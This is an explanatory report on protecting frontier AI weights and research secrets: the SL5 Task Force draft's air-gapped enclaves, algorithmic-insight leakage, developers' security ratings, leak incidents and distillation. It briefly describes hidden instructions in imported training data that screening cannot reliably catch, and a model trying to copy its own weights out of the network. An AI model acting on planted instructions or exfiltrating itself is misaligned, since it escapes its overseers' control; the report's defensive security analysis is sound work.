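The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgements include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this doesn't mean that either company has adopted it. Its threat model is an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

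Under the draft, the developer's most sensitive research takes place on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", along with the few programs that need to read them. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Staff have to test and sign all code before it runs in an enclave, so researchers can't try out new code there.

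The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They are shielded to stop radio signals leaking out, and they contain no wireless devices. Interlocking doors prevent one person from following another inside, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

The network can extend to several buildings, and the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between them. The data passes through both, so a spy who taps the line has to defeat both. Variety helps here as it does in the earlier example, where two AI models must both approve a message. The protection would fail if both devices relied on the same flawed component.

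No customer could use a model on such a network. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for a developer whose models are close to automating its own research, so it earns more from using them internally than from selling access. The insurer's provider has to keep its model reachable from the internet. RAND called for complete isolation at SL5 but made an exception for models in production. If a developer sells access to a model, a thief can target the copies that serve customers, however well the developer guards the others.

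Thiergart and colleagues list several problems that they don't know how to solve. A private company may be unable to vet its staff thoroughly enough without the government's help. It also has to bring in outside training data and code, any of which could contain hidden instructions for the models inside. The draft requires the developer to hold this material in a separate area and screen it, but concedes that current screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker. The experiments on prompt injection detectors support this. The draft also treats the possibility that a model might try to copy its own weights out of the network as a form of insider threat. Many of the same barriers would help, but version 0.1 has no measures designed specifically for it.

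### Research ideas and the cost of secrecy

A thief may not need the weights if the developer's methods leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. It cites research showing that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years' worth of unpublished techniques could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. The saving would be smaller if rivals had already discovered some of the techniques.

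Ideas are much harder to contain than weights. A ten-kilobyte note describing a new training method would take less than a tenth of a second to send under a limit of 1 megabit a second, and an employee could just remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which ideas can leak. The experts they consulted considered human routes, such as careless conversations and conference talks, highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including amateurs.

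Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only some of the information. They define five levels for this too, which build on the levels for weights. The lower two mostly require ordinary good practice, while the upper two could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

Such rules would slow research, because researchers make progress partly by discussing each other's failures and trying ideas quickly. The limits on weight enclaves would also slow research. Developers often want to train a model across several data centres, which requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules might make this impossible or force developers to exchange updates once a day on physical disks.

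There is no agreed estimate of how much time all this would take. In 2024, RAND's experts differed widely on how costly the strictest measures would be and whether they were necessary. A developer that adopted them alone would bear the whole cost while its rivals avoided the slowdown, and part of the benefit would go to people outside the company, such as customers whom a thief might otherwise attack. This is a reason to expect that companies, left to themselves, will spend too little on security.

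### Where developers stand

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it, according to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). By RAND's definitions, both companies could probably keep out most criminals but not a determined government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper neither was "even fully" at SL3.

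Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. An outsider can't see how many people can copy the weights or whether an alarm would go off if one of them tried. A reviewer without this information could have rated the company too low or too high.

But Anthropic had already accepted the main point. According to Faisal, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, described the company's security as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It listed sophisticated insiders and governments using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no other leading developer met that standard either. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders could well fall slightly short of it. The reviews and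 the company's account therefore differ less than the dispute suggests.

Anthropic's earlier commitments used similar limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's ASL-3 security standard, which is different from RAND's SL3. The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists and employees, but covers state-sponsored programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need security strong enough to stop governments from stealing weights, especially if AI began to speed up its own development dramatically. The review scored Anthropic at 10% for setting measurable security thresholds, because the company was vague about how much it would spend on containment.

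METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The policies tie information security and other measures to the danger a model poses. Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL4 for models that could carry out AI research with almost no human involvement and roughly SL3 for slightly less capable models. These are recommendations for the future and don't show which level the company has reached.

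The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts leading developers at roughly SL3. The public assessments therefore agree, but they may draw on the same few people and documents. An inspector with full access, working to a published checklist, would provide much better evidence.

Former officials want the government to do more. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen argued that the companies also need classified threat information and expert help from the government. She acknowledged that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow the development of new models.

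### Leaks and thefts on record

RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. In both cases the developer had given copies to people outside the company, so neither leak shows how hard it is to break into a developer's own network.

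Other incidents exposed information or let people use a model without authorisation, but no weights were taken. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned private details about its technology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models. They had access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it in April from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, and contained it within 90 minutes.

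No government is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model, but this is weak evidence that none has. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out, and a government that succeeded would have good reason to stay silent. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

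### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, doesn't involve taking the weights, although news reports sometimes describe it as theft. A company that does this gets an imitation, which may be much weaker on subjects the company didn't ask about, and still has to pay for training. Someone who steals the weights gets the original model with all its abilities, including any the developer has withheld from the public.

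RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because it counts imitating a model as a threat alongside copying it. But most protections for weights do little to prevent distillation. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about four gigabytes of text, which would pass through a limit of 1 megabit a second in nine hours. The answers are also what the provider sells. The provider can limit how much each customer asks and close suspicious accounts, but a determined company can spread its questions over many accounts.

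Experiments by Angell and colleagues suggested that an imitation of a model can help an attacker develop jailbreaks for the original, although the original weights would allow a more exact search for them.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The accusation concerned the models' outputs, so it isn't evidence that any of the six stole weights. Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Anthropic's September 2026 *Threat Intelligence Report* also includes a section on illicit distillation.

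It is also unclear how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. Reuters reported in November, citing one unnamed US official, that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies' work told Reuters that it was only one of several reasons.
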